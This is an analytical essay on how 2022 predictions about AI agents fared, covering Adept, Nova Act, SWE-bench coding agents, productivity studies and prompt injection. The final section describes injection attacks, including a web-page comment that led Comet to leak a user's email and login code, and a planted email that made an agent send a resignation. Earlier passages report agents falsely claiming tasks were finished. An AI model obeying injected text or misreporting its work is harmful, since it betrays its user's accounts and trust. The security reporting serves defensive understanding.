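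By mid-2024 Adept was selling to companies. MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team* quotes Adept's claims that it had "happy beta customers" and had automated workflows of up to dozens of steps in important business systems. If the claims were accurate, these were real uses, but a company that still describes its customers as beta testers is far from having millions of users.

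On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that Luan, four other co-founders and part of the team were joining Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) put Adept's value at more than $1 billion and said the start-up had held talks with other technology companies, including Meta, which decided against a deal. Amazon paid an undisclosed sum for a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology. About 20 of Adept's roughly 100 staff stayed. Adept said, as quoted by GeekWire, that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models.

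The remaining team's next post, in August 2024, introduced the Adept Workflow Language, which let users write sequences of actions to perform on web pages. Two years earlier the company had looked forward to a time when nobody would have to learn the "quirky language" of each software tool. Because the workflow language ran on a model that could read a screen, its workflows may have kept working after website changes that would break an older script. But users had to specify the steps themselves, which made it much closer to the automation business from which Luan had distinguished Adept than to the assistant Vaswani described.

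Adept's fate is weak evidence about its forecasts, because a small company can run out of money even when its ideas succeed elsewhere. The systems the same people built with Amazon's funding, and the rival systems they competed with, are better evidence.

### Nova Act and the reliability of a click

In March 2025 the AGI Lab, a research group Luan led at Amazon, released a preview of Nova Act, a model for controlling a web browser. By then Anthropic and OpenAI both offered developers models that could operate a screen. Amazon wrote that the best models completed 30% to 60% of tasks in web browsers, and that agents given only a high-level goal still needed "constant human hovering and supervision".

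With Amazon's Nova Act, a developer breaks a job into small commands, such as "search" or "check out", instead of giving the agent a high-level goal. The developer can add instructions where needed, for instance to decline an offer of insurance. Ordinary code runs between the commands and can check that a step has worked or enter a password without involving the model. One of Amazon's demonstrations ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday evening, a job in which the steps hardly vary.

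Small commands depend on finding the right element on the screen, so Amazon measured how well the model does this. In the tests below, the model receives an instruction and must identify the correct element on a page.

| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements made of text | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Icons and other visual elements | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
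| A mixture of interface elements | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon ran all of these tests itself with simple prompts, and it acknowledged that better prompts might raise its rivals' scores. Nova Act led by a few points on two tests and came last on the third.

Click accuracy matters because errors compound. If a single wrong click ruins a ten-click Salesforce job like the one in Adept's video, an agent that gets 93.9% of its clicks right completes the job 53% of the time, and one that gets 88.3% right completes it 29% of the time. These rates are close to the range Amazon gave for whole browser tasks, though the match is partly luck, since those tasks vary in length. In practice, an agent can notice a wrong click and go back, and many buttons are easier to find than the ones in a test. Without any recovery, an agent would need to get about 99% of its clicks right to complete the job nine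 times out of ten.

When Amazon released the full service on 2 December 2025, it reported in *Building AI agents that actually work* that customers were reaching 90% reliability on workflows such as updating a customer's record. It acknowledged that most agents "only work sometimes" and credited the improvement to reinforcement learning in replicas of customer databases, travel sites and project-management tools. In March the group had written that agents needed to learn this way across many environments, because fine-tuning on demonstrations was not enough. Adept had planned the same kind of training in 2022, though it had also expected users' feedback to contribute a good deal.

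It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The 30% to 60% success rates were for varied tasks with a stated goal, while the 90% rate was for routines that customers had chosen, broken down and tested. A narrower job raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. Amazon published both figures, the first about its field and the second about its own product, but no test of one model on both kinds of task.

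The customers it named had mostly narrow uses. Hertz, the car-rental company, used Nova Act to test whether people could make, change and cancel bookings on its site, and said checks that had taken weeks now took hours. The password manager 1Password used a single prompt to log in to hundreds of websites. Sola, a start-up that automates office routines for other businesses, described processes that ran hundreds of thousands of times a month. Its co-founder said older automations had broken whenever a website changed, a problem with scripted automation that a model reading the screen ought to fix.

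Companies paid for agents of the kind Adept had proposed to do a few common tasks over and over, roughly as the commenter of 2022 had suspected. The agents were useful because they were restricted to jobs with little ambiguity, which the Algorithmic Bridge essay had dismissed as probably too limiting.

Luan left Amazon early in 2026. By then, GeekWire found, four of the five Adept co-founders who had moved there were gone. In his farewell post, he claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". GeekWire reported that two of the former founders were at Meta and one was at Databricks, a data company, which is consistent with his claim but far from enough to prove it.

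### The route around the screen

A program can also let other programs use its functions directly, through an application programming interface (API). If a booking site has an API, software can reserve a room by sending a line of text with the dates and the guest's name. An agent using the API doesn't have to read a page or click the right button, and it gets a reply showing whether the booking went through.

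Adept planned from the start for its system to use APIs. In *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, written for the investment firm Greylock, Motamedi (2022) explained that Adept would train its system on every software tool and API, and the ACT-1 post mentions APIs as well as web apps. Most of the later work on agents that use APIs came from outside Adept, including OpenAI's function calling. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing the functions a service offers, so that any agent that follows the standard can use them without custom work.

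APIs and screen control complement each other more than they compete. Amazon wrote in March 2025 that most agents were limited to jobs fully covered by APIs, "which few are". Its Alexa+ assistant used Nova Act to operate a website when its connected services lacked the APIs for a job. Nova Act could also call an API in the middle of a browser task. It presumably makes sense for an agent to use an API where one exists and the screen elsewhere, since using the screen is slower and more error-prone.

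A third way is for the agent to write code that drives the browser. In Webwright, a web agent from Microsoft, the model uses the command line, where it can write and run a script instead of choosing one click at a time. The researchers found that the model often declared a task finished when it wasn't, as the weaker models in Auto-GPT had done in 2023. Webwright therefore makes the model rerun its final script in a fresh folder and judge the result from the logs and screenshots before the scaffold accepts the task as done. Long runs also became too long for the model's input, so the scaffold summarizes the history every 20 steps.

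### Adept's forecasts at the end of 2025

Adept had written that GUIs would "soon" seem as archaic as landline phones, but at the end of 2025, three years later, most people still operated their computers with a mouse, a keyboard and a touchscreen. The agents Adept's founders had built were clicking on the same buttons as human users. Deniz Birlikci, who worked on Amazon's Nova Act, still placed the change in the future at its launch, predicting that there would soon be more AI agents than people browsing the web. Adept's forecast was wrong for this period, with the main exception of programming, where typed requests did begin to replace menus.

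The Algorithmic Bridge essay made a milder prediction that proved more accurate. It expected prompting to become, within a few years, as common as smartphones were in 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which is far short of smartphone use but still a very large number of people talking to a computer in ordinary language. Most of them wanted an answer or a piece of writing, though, and still used their other software by hand. Adept was right that people would start typing requests, but it expected those requests to operate other software sooner than they did.

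The forecast about beginners came true for some kinds of work. For example, someone with no training could get a competent letter or a simple program from a chatbot. For operating unfamiliar software, evidence from Nova Act suggests the forecast did not come true. Nova Act was most reliable when its user already knew the routine well enough to divide it into steps, and finer control also required the user to write some Python. Sola's co-founder described the aim as putting automation in the hands of people who "understand the work". Such users would not need to program but would still need expertise, which is a real gain but less than Adept promised.

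Developers did write many manuals for models, in the form of the descriptions that accompany function calling and the Model Context Protocol. These specify what a command does and what information it needs. Adept predicted that such manuals would replace the ones for people, but they did not. A person stuck in Salesforce in 2025 could ask a chatbot instead of a forum where to find a setting, but still had to change it themselves.

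Nothing on record by the end of 2025 supports Adept's claim that action transformers would speed up breakthroughs in all fields, including drug design and engineering. In 2025, Amazon advertised Nova Act for website tests, logins and updates to business records. AI did contribute to science in those years, but through specialized models, such as those that predict protein shapes, and through language models that reasoned and wrote code. An agent that fills in forms might free some of a scientist's time, but nobody has measured whether this led to any discovery sooner.

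Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite-internet business, used Nova Act to test its own website. The agent chose its actions as it went the first time it ran each test. After that, the system replayed the recorded steps without the model, which was three times faster and avoided the cost of running the model. If a replayed test takes 20 seconds, the first run took about a minute, so the agent caused roughly two-thirds of the wait, a delay that a user would notice. On this evidence, Adept's forecast of imperceptible delays was wrong, although Amazon said in March 2025 that page loading limited even the fastest agents.

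The replay also avoids the problem Xiao had with Auto-GPT of paying for the same solution twice. Amazon Leo paid for the model only when a test was new or the website had changed. Limiting the agent to those cases was also the practical way to deal with its slowness on repeated jobs.

Adept claimed that ACT-1 could correct a mistake after feedback and would become more useful with each interaction. The first is easier, and later models routinely correct a mistake after one hint, as ACT-1 did with the spreadsheet, because the hint becomes part of their input. The second requires lasting improvement, which the products of 2025 approached differently. A developer who tells Nova Act to refuse the insurance has fixed that workflow permanently, but the instruction is stored in the developer's script. The model itself improved through practice on simulated sites. ACT-1 was also supposed to learn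 to ask when a request was unclear. Nova Act could pass a problem to a human supervisor when it was released, according to AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025), while Amazon still listed agents "humble enough to ask for help" among its hopes.

Luan's deadline of two to three years passed between March 2025 and March 2026 without an assistant that could be trusted to design a car part and test it across several programs. Vaswani's later deadline had just passed when Yuan and colleagues published *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026. The OSWorld benchmark tests agents on ordinary desktop software, which they operate through the screen. The best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in the new version. Agents may do much better on a routine that someone has broken into steps and rehearsed, as Amazon's customers did, but Vaswani had hoped for extremely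 general models that used a very large set of tools reliably.

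## Coding agents, 2024 to 2025

Language-model agents came closer to what Adept had promised in programming than in any other field. By the end of 2025, a developer could describe a change in a few sentences, leave an agent to work in a real software project, and come back to a finished edit. Little in the 2022 documents suggested that this would happen in programming first.

### What people expected of code in 2022

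Language models could already write code in 2022, but mostly in short pieces. In June of that year GitHub launched Copilot, an assistant that suggested how to continue the code a programmer was typing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes it as an autocomplete tool and the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a language model. HumanEval, a common coding test at the time, mostly posed self-contained problems that a model could solve in a few lines.

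None of SayCan, ReAct and ACT-1 worked on software projects. Adept's broad goal implicitly included programming, but its demonstrations did not. Marcus did not expect AI to write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines by 2029. Richards's claim that Auto-GPT could improve its own code came later, in April 2023.

The early coding agents did, however, grow out of the work of 2022. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote ReAct, helped create both the benchmark that developers came to use to evaluate these agents and one of the first agents to do well on it.

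### A test made from real repairs

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built their benchmark, SWE-bench, from repairs that programmers had already made. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before accepting) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem, known as an issue, and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each repair and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test failed before and passed afterwards.

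For each case, a model receives the issue, averaging 195 words, and the project's full code from before the repair, averaging 438,000 lines. It must write a change without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. The issue counts as solved only if every test passes, including a median of 51 that check whether the change has broken something else. The human repairs averaged only 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make them.

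The models of 2023 could not read 438,000 lines at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick files whose wording resembled the issue. The model read those files and wrote its whole change in one go. It could not open another file or run anything. Claude 2, the best model, solved 1.96% of the issues. More than half of its changes were in a form that the standard patching program could not apply. In one setting, the search supplied none of the right files for almost half the issues. But bad searches explain only part of the failure, because Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human had edited.

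### How a coding agent works

A coding agent does the same job in steps. It reads the issue, searches the project for the relevant code, edits a file, runs the program or its tests, reads any errors, and repeats until the model decides the work is finished. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in a ReAct-style loop of this kind, with commands that ran on a real computer.

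One of their published runs concerns Requests, a Python library that programs use to fetch web pages. Each request uses a method, such as GET. If a program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET', the library turned it into text that included the letter b and the quotation marks. No web server recognises that as a method, so the user got a "404 Not Found" error. The agent took ten steps, some of which the table combines.

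| Thought | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The issue names the file sessions.py | Find files with that name | Two matches, one of them a leftover copy |
| The copy in the main folder is the right one | Open it | The first 100 of 671 lines |
| The faulty conversion is not on this screen | Search the file for it | It occurs on line 428 |
| This line needs a closer look | Go to line 428 | The code around the line |
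| Bytes must become ordinary text first | Replace the line with four new ones | The edited file |
| A script can check the repair | Create a file and write a request with b'GET' in it | The new script |
| Run it | Run the script | Status 200, meaning success |
| The repair works | Delete the script and submit | The final change |

The change passed the hidden tests, but the run was less careful than it looks. The agent's first thought was to reproduce the bug, but it ran its script only after the edit, so the success message does not show that the script would have failed before. The human fix replaced the faulty call with an existing library function. The agent wrote its own version, even though that function's name was on the first screen it opened.

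In another run the agent had to search for "--notes", and the search program interpreted the dashes as one of its own options. The agent repeated the command and got the same error. On the third attempt it dropped the dashes and found the file. ReAct's Wikipedia agent and Auto-GPT had often failed to stop repeating themselves in this way. The error message probably helped here, because it came from a real program and described the problem.

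### How much the loop added

GPT-4 Turbo attempted the same 300 issues, a simpler selection from the benchmark, in several set-ups. Its weights did not change between them.

| Set-up | Issues solved | Average cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Files picked by search, one answer | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's own commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

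Letting the model act and read the results roughly quadrupled its score, and giving it better commands raised the score by another 64%. SWE-agent solved 12.47% of all 2,294 SWE-bench issues.

The researchers had designed those commands around the habits of language models. Their file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Showing 30 lines instead lowered the score from 18.0% to 14.3%, and showing the whole file lowered it to 12.7%. The edit command rejected any change that introduced a Python syntax error, and removing this check lowered the score by three points. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many text editors made for people do, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% without any special search tool. The model tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget.

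Mistakes still spoiled many runs. More than half included at least one rejected edit. An agent starting on an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it accepted, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. This looks like errors compounding, though part of the drop must come from difficult edits being more likely to fail in the first place. The researchers had another model sort the unsolved cases by cause, and it attributed about half to fixes that were wrong or too narrow and 23% to a series of failed edits.

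The best-known coding agent of early 2024 was Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March as "the first AI software engineer". In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly sampled issues, or 13.86%. The sampling error is about 1.4 points in either direction, so this result is hard to distinguish from SWE-agent's. The report also includes a good example of how running tests helps. One issue included an instruction to add a line that used a variable before it was defined. Devin added the line as instructed, ran the tests, read the errors and corrected its code.

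When Cognition also gave Devin the hidden tests, Devin solved 23 of 100 issues. Cognition points out that this result is not comparable with the others because some of the tests reveal the answer. One test required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue.

### From 2% to 80%

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Most well-known scores since then are for this set.

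| System | Reported | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, files picked by search | October 2023 | All 2,294 | 1.96% |
| Devin | March 2024 | Random 570 | 13.86% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | May 2024 | All 2,294 | 12.47% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | July 2025 | Verified | 65% |
| mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Verified | 74% |
| Best reported score | February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% |

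The rows do not form a single series because the test changed. According to Global Biz Outlook's *OpenAI’s SWE-bench Verified launched*, GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original problems, so switching to the Verified set doubled the same model's score. On the Verified set alone, the share of issues solved rose from a third to about four-fifths in a year and a half.

Scaffolds did not become more elaborate over this period. Mini-SWE-agent, from the group that made SWE-agent, drops nearly all the special commands that gave the older program its lead. The SWE-bench team, which uses it to compare models on equal terms, describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop" with a command line. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page puts the agent itself at about 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts about 9,000 lines for the whole package, which includes the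 code for running commands and calling the models.

In 2024, a good interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% in the bare loop, within seven points of the best reported result with any scaffold, and some of that gap may come from the difference in models. This result strongly supports Vanhoucke's view that a better language model is enough to improve the system around it, at least where the system can run code. It is also the best result for ReAct's basic design, although the models that made the design work had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning.

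### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Progress had slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them.

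Some tests were too narrow. One task was to make a drawing tool read Python's type hints, but the hidden test required a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. Other tests were too broad. One human-written fix solved three separate problems, and its tests checked all three, but the model was given a description of only one.

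About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were therefore faulty. A system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining range measured something other than skill.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of some repairs, and Gemini did so from little more than a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which accounted for about six points of its score. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that the issue did not explicitly ask for and that the project had added in a later version.

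Bad tests lower the scores and remembered answers raise them, and nobody has worked out the net effect. Memory seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. Jimenez and colleagues had compared issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, so early systems that had presumably seen much of the same code got little help from it. OpenAI's case is about the last few points, where companies were competing. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

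### Why code came first

The tests programmers write for their own use also give coding agents the feedback they need. A test passes or fails within seconds or minutes, without a person watching, and a failure usually shows where the problem is. SayCan and ACT-1, by contrast, both depended on people to judge the result.

The same verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training models to imitate human repairs had been only partly successful. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on about 10,000 such repairs. When given the right files, the larger of the two solved 91 issues, compared with 110 for Claude 2. When the search program chose the files, it solved only 0.7% of issues. The repairs had taught it what a fix looks like, but they don't record how the programmer found where to make it. A model that practises in a loop can also learn to find the right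 place.

Mistakes in code are also easy to contain and undo. Developers save their work in commits, which they can reverse, and an agent can work on its own copy of the project. An agent that stays inside its copy can therefore make millions of mistakes, which, as Marcus had pointed out, a home robot can't do.

Finally, coding suits language models because code, error messages and commands are all text, and models had already been trained on a great deal of it. The models of 2024 could not work reliably from images of a screen, so Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave theirs a text viewer instead of an ordinary code editor. They also pointed out that researchers can reshape a digital environment to suit the agent, whereas a robot has to work within the fixed limits of its surroundings.

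A rival explanation is that companies put their money into coding. Contrary Research, which publishes research on start-ups for investors, reports that companies working on autonomous software development received $8.2 billion in investment in 2024. It also reports that Copilot gained 400,000 subscribers in its first month on sale, so investors knew early that programmers would pay for such tools.

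Money doesn't explain the early progress of coding agents. SWE-agent, built by a university group using commercial models without retraining them, did about as well as a venture-backed product. Adept's founders had plenty of money, first from investors and then from Amazon, but Nova Act was still reliable mainly on rehearsed routines. Amazon also had to build the replica websites and databases in which its agent practised, whereas GitHub already had a large supply of code with tests.

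Investment probably mattered much more after 2024, when progress depended on costly training. But by then its effect is hard to separate from that of feedback, since investors like a field where rising scores show progress every few months. Most likely, tests made code the easiest area in which to improve agents, and this attracted investment that improved them further.

### Coding agents in use

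In 2025 coding agents moved from benchmarks into ordinary work. Anthropic's Claude Code typically runs on the developer's own machine, where the developer can watch and interrupt it. OpenAI's Codex can also work remotely, taking a task and returning later with a pull request. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as an agent listed as co-author of a commit. It estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the projects had adopted one, a high rate for tools only a few months old. This estimate does not measure how much the agents wrote, but METR (2026) gives a rough figure of about 4% for Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub.

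METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, ran the most careful test of whether such tools save time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

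The sixteen people were a small and unusual group. One of them, who describes the experience on domenic.me, worked on a project that rebuilds most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who knows such a project well already knows where to look, so an agent that finds the right file saves them little time. METR doubted that the result would hold for developers in general. It had more confidence in its finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up (METR, 2025).

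METR began a new study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, it estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

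Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without an agent and 2 hours with one. The whole list takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

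METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In a progress report from the same month, METR stated more firmly that recent models bring "material acceleration". The study's more cautious assessment is the better guide. Of the two studies, only the early 2025 trial had a clear result, and it tested tools that developers had largely stopped using by the end of the year.

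Demirer and colleagues measured output instead of time. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller at each later stage of the work.

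| Measure | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits | 180% |
| Separate projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy stretch, so some of the increase may not come from the tool. To check for this, the researchers matched developers on their recent activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Such a bias would inflate the commits more than it would explain the gap between commits and releases.

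Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output *Y* depends on the code supplied, *A*, and human effort, *H*:

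*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *H* stays the same and the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21%. If the code increases seventeenfold, output rises by 26%, which is the limit however much code is added. The real process has several stages and unequal weights, but the formula shows why a huge increase in code can lead to only a modest increase in software.

The effect on app use has been even smaller. The researchers found more new apps since the middle of 2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four marketplaces they tracked. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

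SWE-bench treats an issue as finished once the tests pass, so it has no equivalent of the stage where the gains disappeared. Its tests don't check for duplicated code like that in the Requests repair, which a maintainer would have noticed only by reading the change.

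## Warnings made in 2022 about harmful actions and hostile text

A coding agent that works on its own copy of a project can do little lasting damage, but one with access to a mailbox, a bank account or a live database can do a lot. In 2022, some people who built or wrote about agents worried about what an agent might do by itself, while others worried about what a stranger might get it to do.

### What people warned about

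In the ReAct paper's ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that a language model connected to the web or to physical surroundings might look up private information or take harmful actions. For this reason, they limited their own agent's commands so that it could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its WebShop purchases were not real. They asked other researchers to be aware of the risks before designing larger experiments. The warning describes no particular accident, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. The precaution is more informative, because an agent can't take an action that its scaffold doesn't offer, however badly the model chooses.

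Adept wanted its model to use every piece of software, so it could not limit the model to a short list of harmless commands. It wrote that systems like ACT-1 could cause harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". Adept promised to use human feedback on a large scale to keep its models in line with what users wanted. It planned to prevent misuse by combining machine-learning techniques with "careful, staged deployment".

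Neither document mentions a third party who wants the agent to work against its user. The software developer Simon Willison had described that kind of attack on 12 September 2022, two days before Adept's announcement, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He discussed an experiment that Riley Goodside had shown the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, even when the request included a warning that the text might contain such a trick. Willison named the attack prompt injection. He considered it a security flaw because developers were already building products by pasting customers' text into a prompt.

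Within days, people were attacking a real product, a GPT-3 Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up had released to answer posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the US president. This took no programming skill because an attacker could do it with a sentence in English.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the attacks in his newsletter, *Import AI 303*, and compared them to adversarial examples, which are images altered so subtly that people notice nothing but vision systems mislabel them. Most remedies for adversarial examples still relied on larger models and more data, and they did not always work. He expected language models to have the same trouble, since "attackers only need to win once while defenders need to win every day". In the next item, about ACT-1, he observed that an AI taking many steps on a computer was exactly the kind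 that safety researchers worried about. He did not connect the two items, although an injection could do much more harm through an agent like ACT-1 than through a translation tool.

### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

Willison first compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data.

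OpenAI already offered a model with separate inputs for instructions and text, but the attack still worked on it. In an April 2023 update, Willison wrote that his proposed solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with existing language models. Most companies later gave developers a separate place for their own instructions, the system prompt, but he found that this was not fully reliable either.

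David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A database engine treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training can make the model give more weight to text marked as instructions, but this changes the probabilities without creating a barrier between instructions and data.

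An agent has to act on some of what it reads. In ReAct's Colorado example, the agent searched for the High Plains because a page had mentioned them. Some tasks also require an agent to follow a page's instructions, such as those on an application form. The model therefore has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

Willison pointed out that a user who tricks a chatbot into giving a strange answer in private does little harm. An agent, however, reads text written by strangers while holding its user's permissions. If it sorts someone's email, anyone who knows the address can send it text, and the agent can open and send messages that the stranger can't. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. David C wrote that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy,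 but that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers should limit the damage instead of counting on a fix.

In September 2022 many people proposed having a second model detect attacks. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, replied that an attacker could write text to fool the detector too. A strict filter would also block harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection that somebody wanted to translate. His main objection was that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good against people who are looking for the remaining 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

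1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

At *q* = 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Small failure rates also compound over an agent's long tasks, but here the attacker can choose the number of attempts.

### Attacks on browser agents in 2025

In July 2025 researchers at the browser company Brave tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user only asked for a summary of a page, but a comment on the page contained hidden instructions. The assistant followed them and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

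Perplexity released its first fix two days after the report, and a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. Brave believed the flaw was fixed by 13 August and published its account on 20 August, then found that it still wasn't fully fixed. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed another way to attack Comet in October, along with a flaw in the Fellou browser. Brave was building a rival assistant and had a reason to look for flaws in Comet, but its timeline shows how hard the first flaw was to fix.

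OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that month. Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers soon manipulated the browser's agent with a few words hidden in a document or a link. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacked Atlas with a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. The model could try a draft in a simulation, read a record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. It found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and some of its attacks steered the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

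All of these were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the danger was real but not how many people it harmed. Developers acknowledged the danger. In October, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement reprinted in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic wrote in November that no browser agent was immune. In December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

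Willison's warning was therefore the most accurate of 2022. He identified the flaw, explained why the obvious remedies would fail, and wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no idea how to beat it reliably. Three years later, the companies selling agents had no complete solution. Clark's comparison with adversarial images has also held up better than the comparison with SQL injection, which David C called dangerous because it suggests a complete cure exists. Better models and more training made attacks rarer but did not end them, as had happened with adversarial images.

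### Asking the user first

Willison suggested in 2022 that a person might have to approve the most dangerous actions, and the products of 2025 largely worked that way. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing an extension that let its model Claude operate the Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), users chose which sites it could visit, and it prompted them for confirmation before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Atlas had similar confirmations and some further restrictions.

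| Safeguard | What it costs the user |
|---|---|
| Confirmation before a purchase or an email | The job stops until the user answers |
| Permission for each site | The user has to decide which sites to trust |
| "Watch Mode" on sensitive sites | The agent pauses if the user leaves the tab |
| "Logged-out mode" | The agent can't use the user's accounts |
| Narrow instructions | The user has to divide up the job |

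The safeguards of 2025 limit how much a user can delegate to an agent. In Vaswani's example of an assistant that arranges a cinema trip for a group of friends, the user would have to give the agent access to a calendar and a mailbox, then approve the purchase and the email. OpenAI advised against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which is close to what Adept had hoped people would be able to ask for.

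A confirmation helps only if the user reads it and can tell that something is wrong. Willison thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. He tried Atlas on GitHub and a bank's website, and Watch Mode did not seem to start on either.

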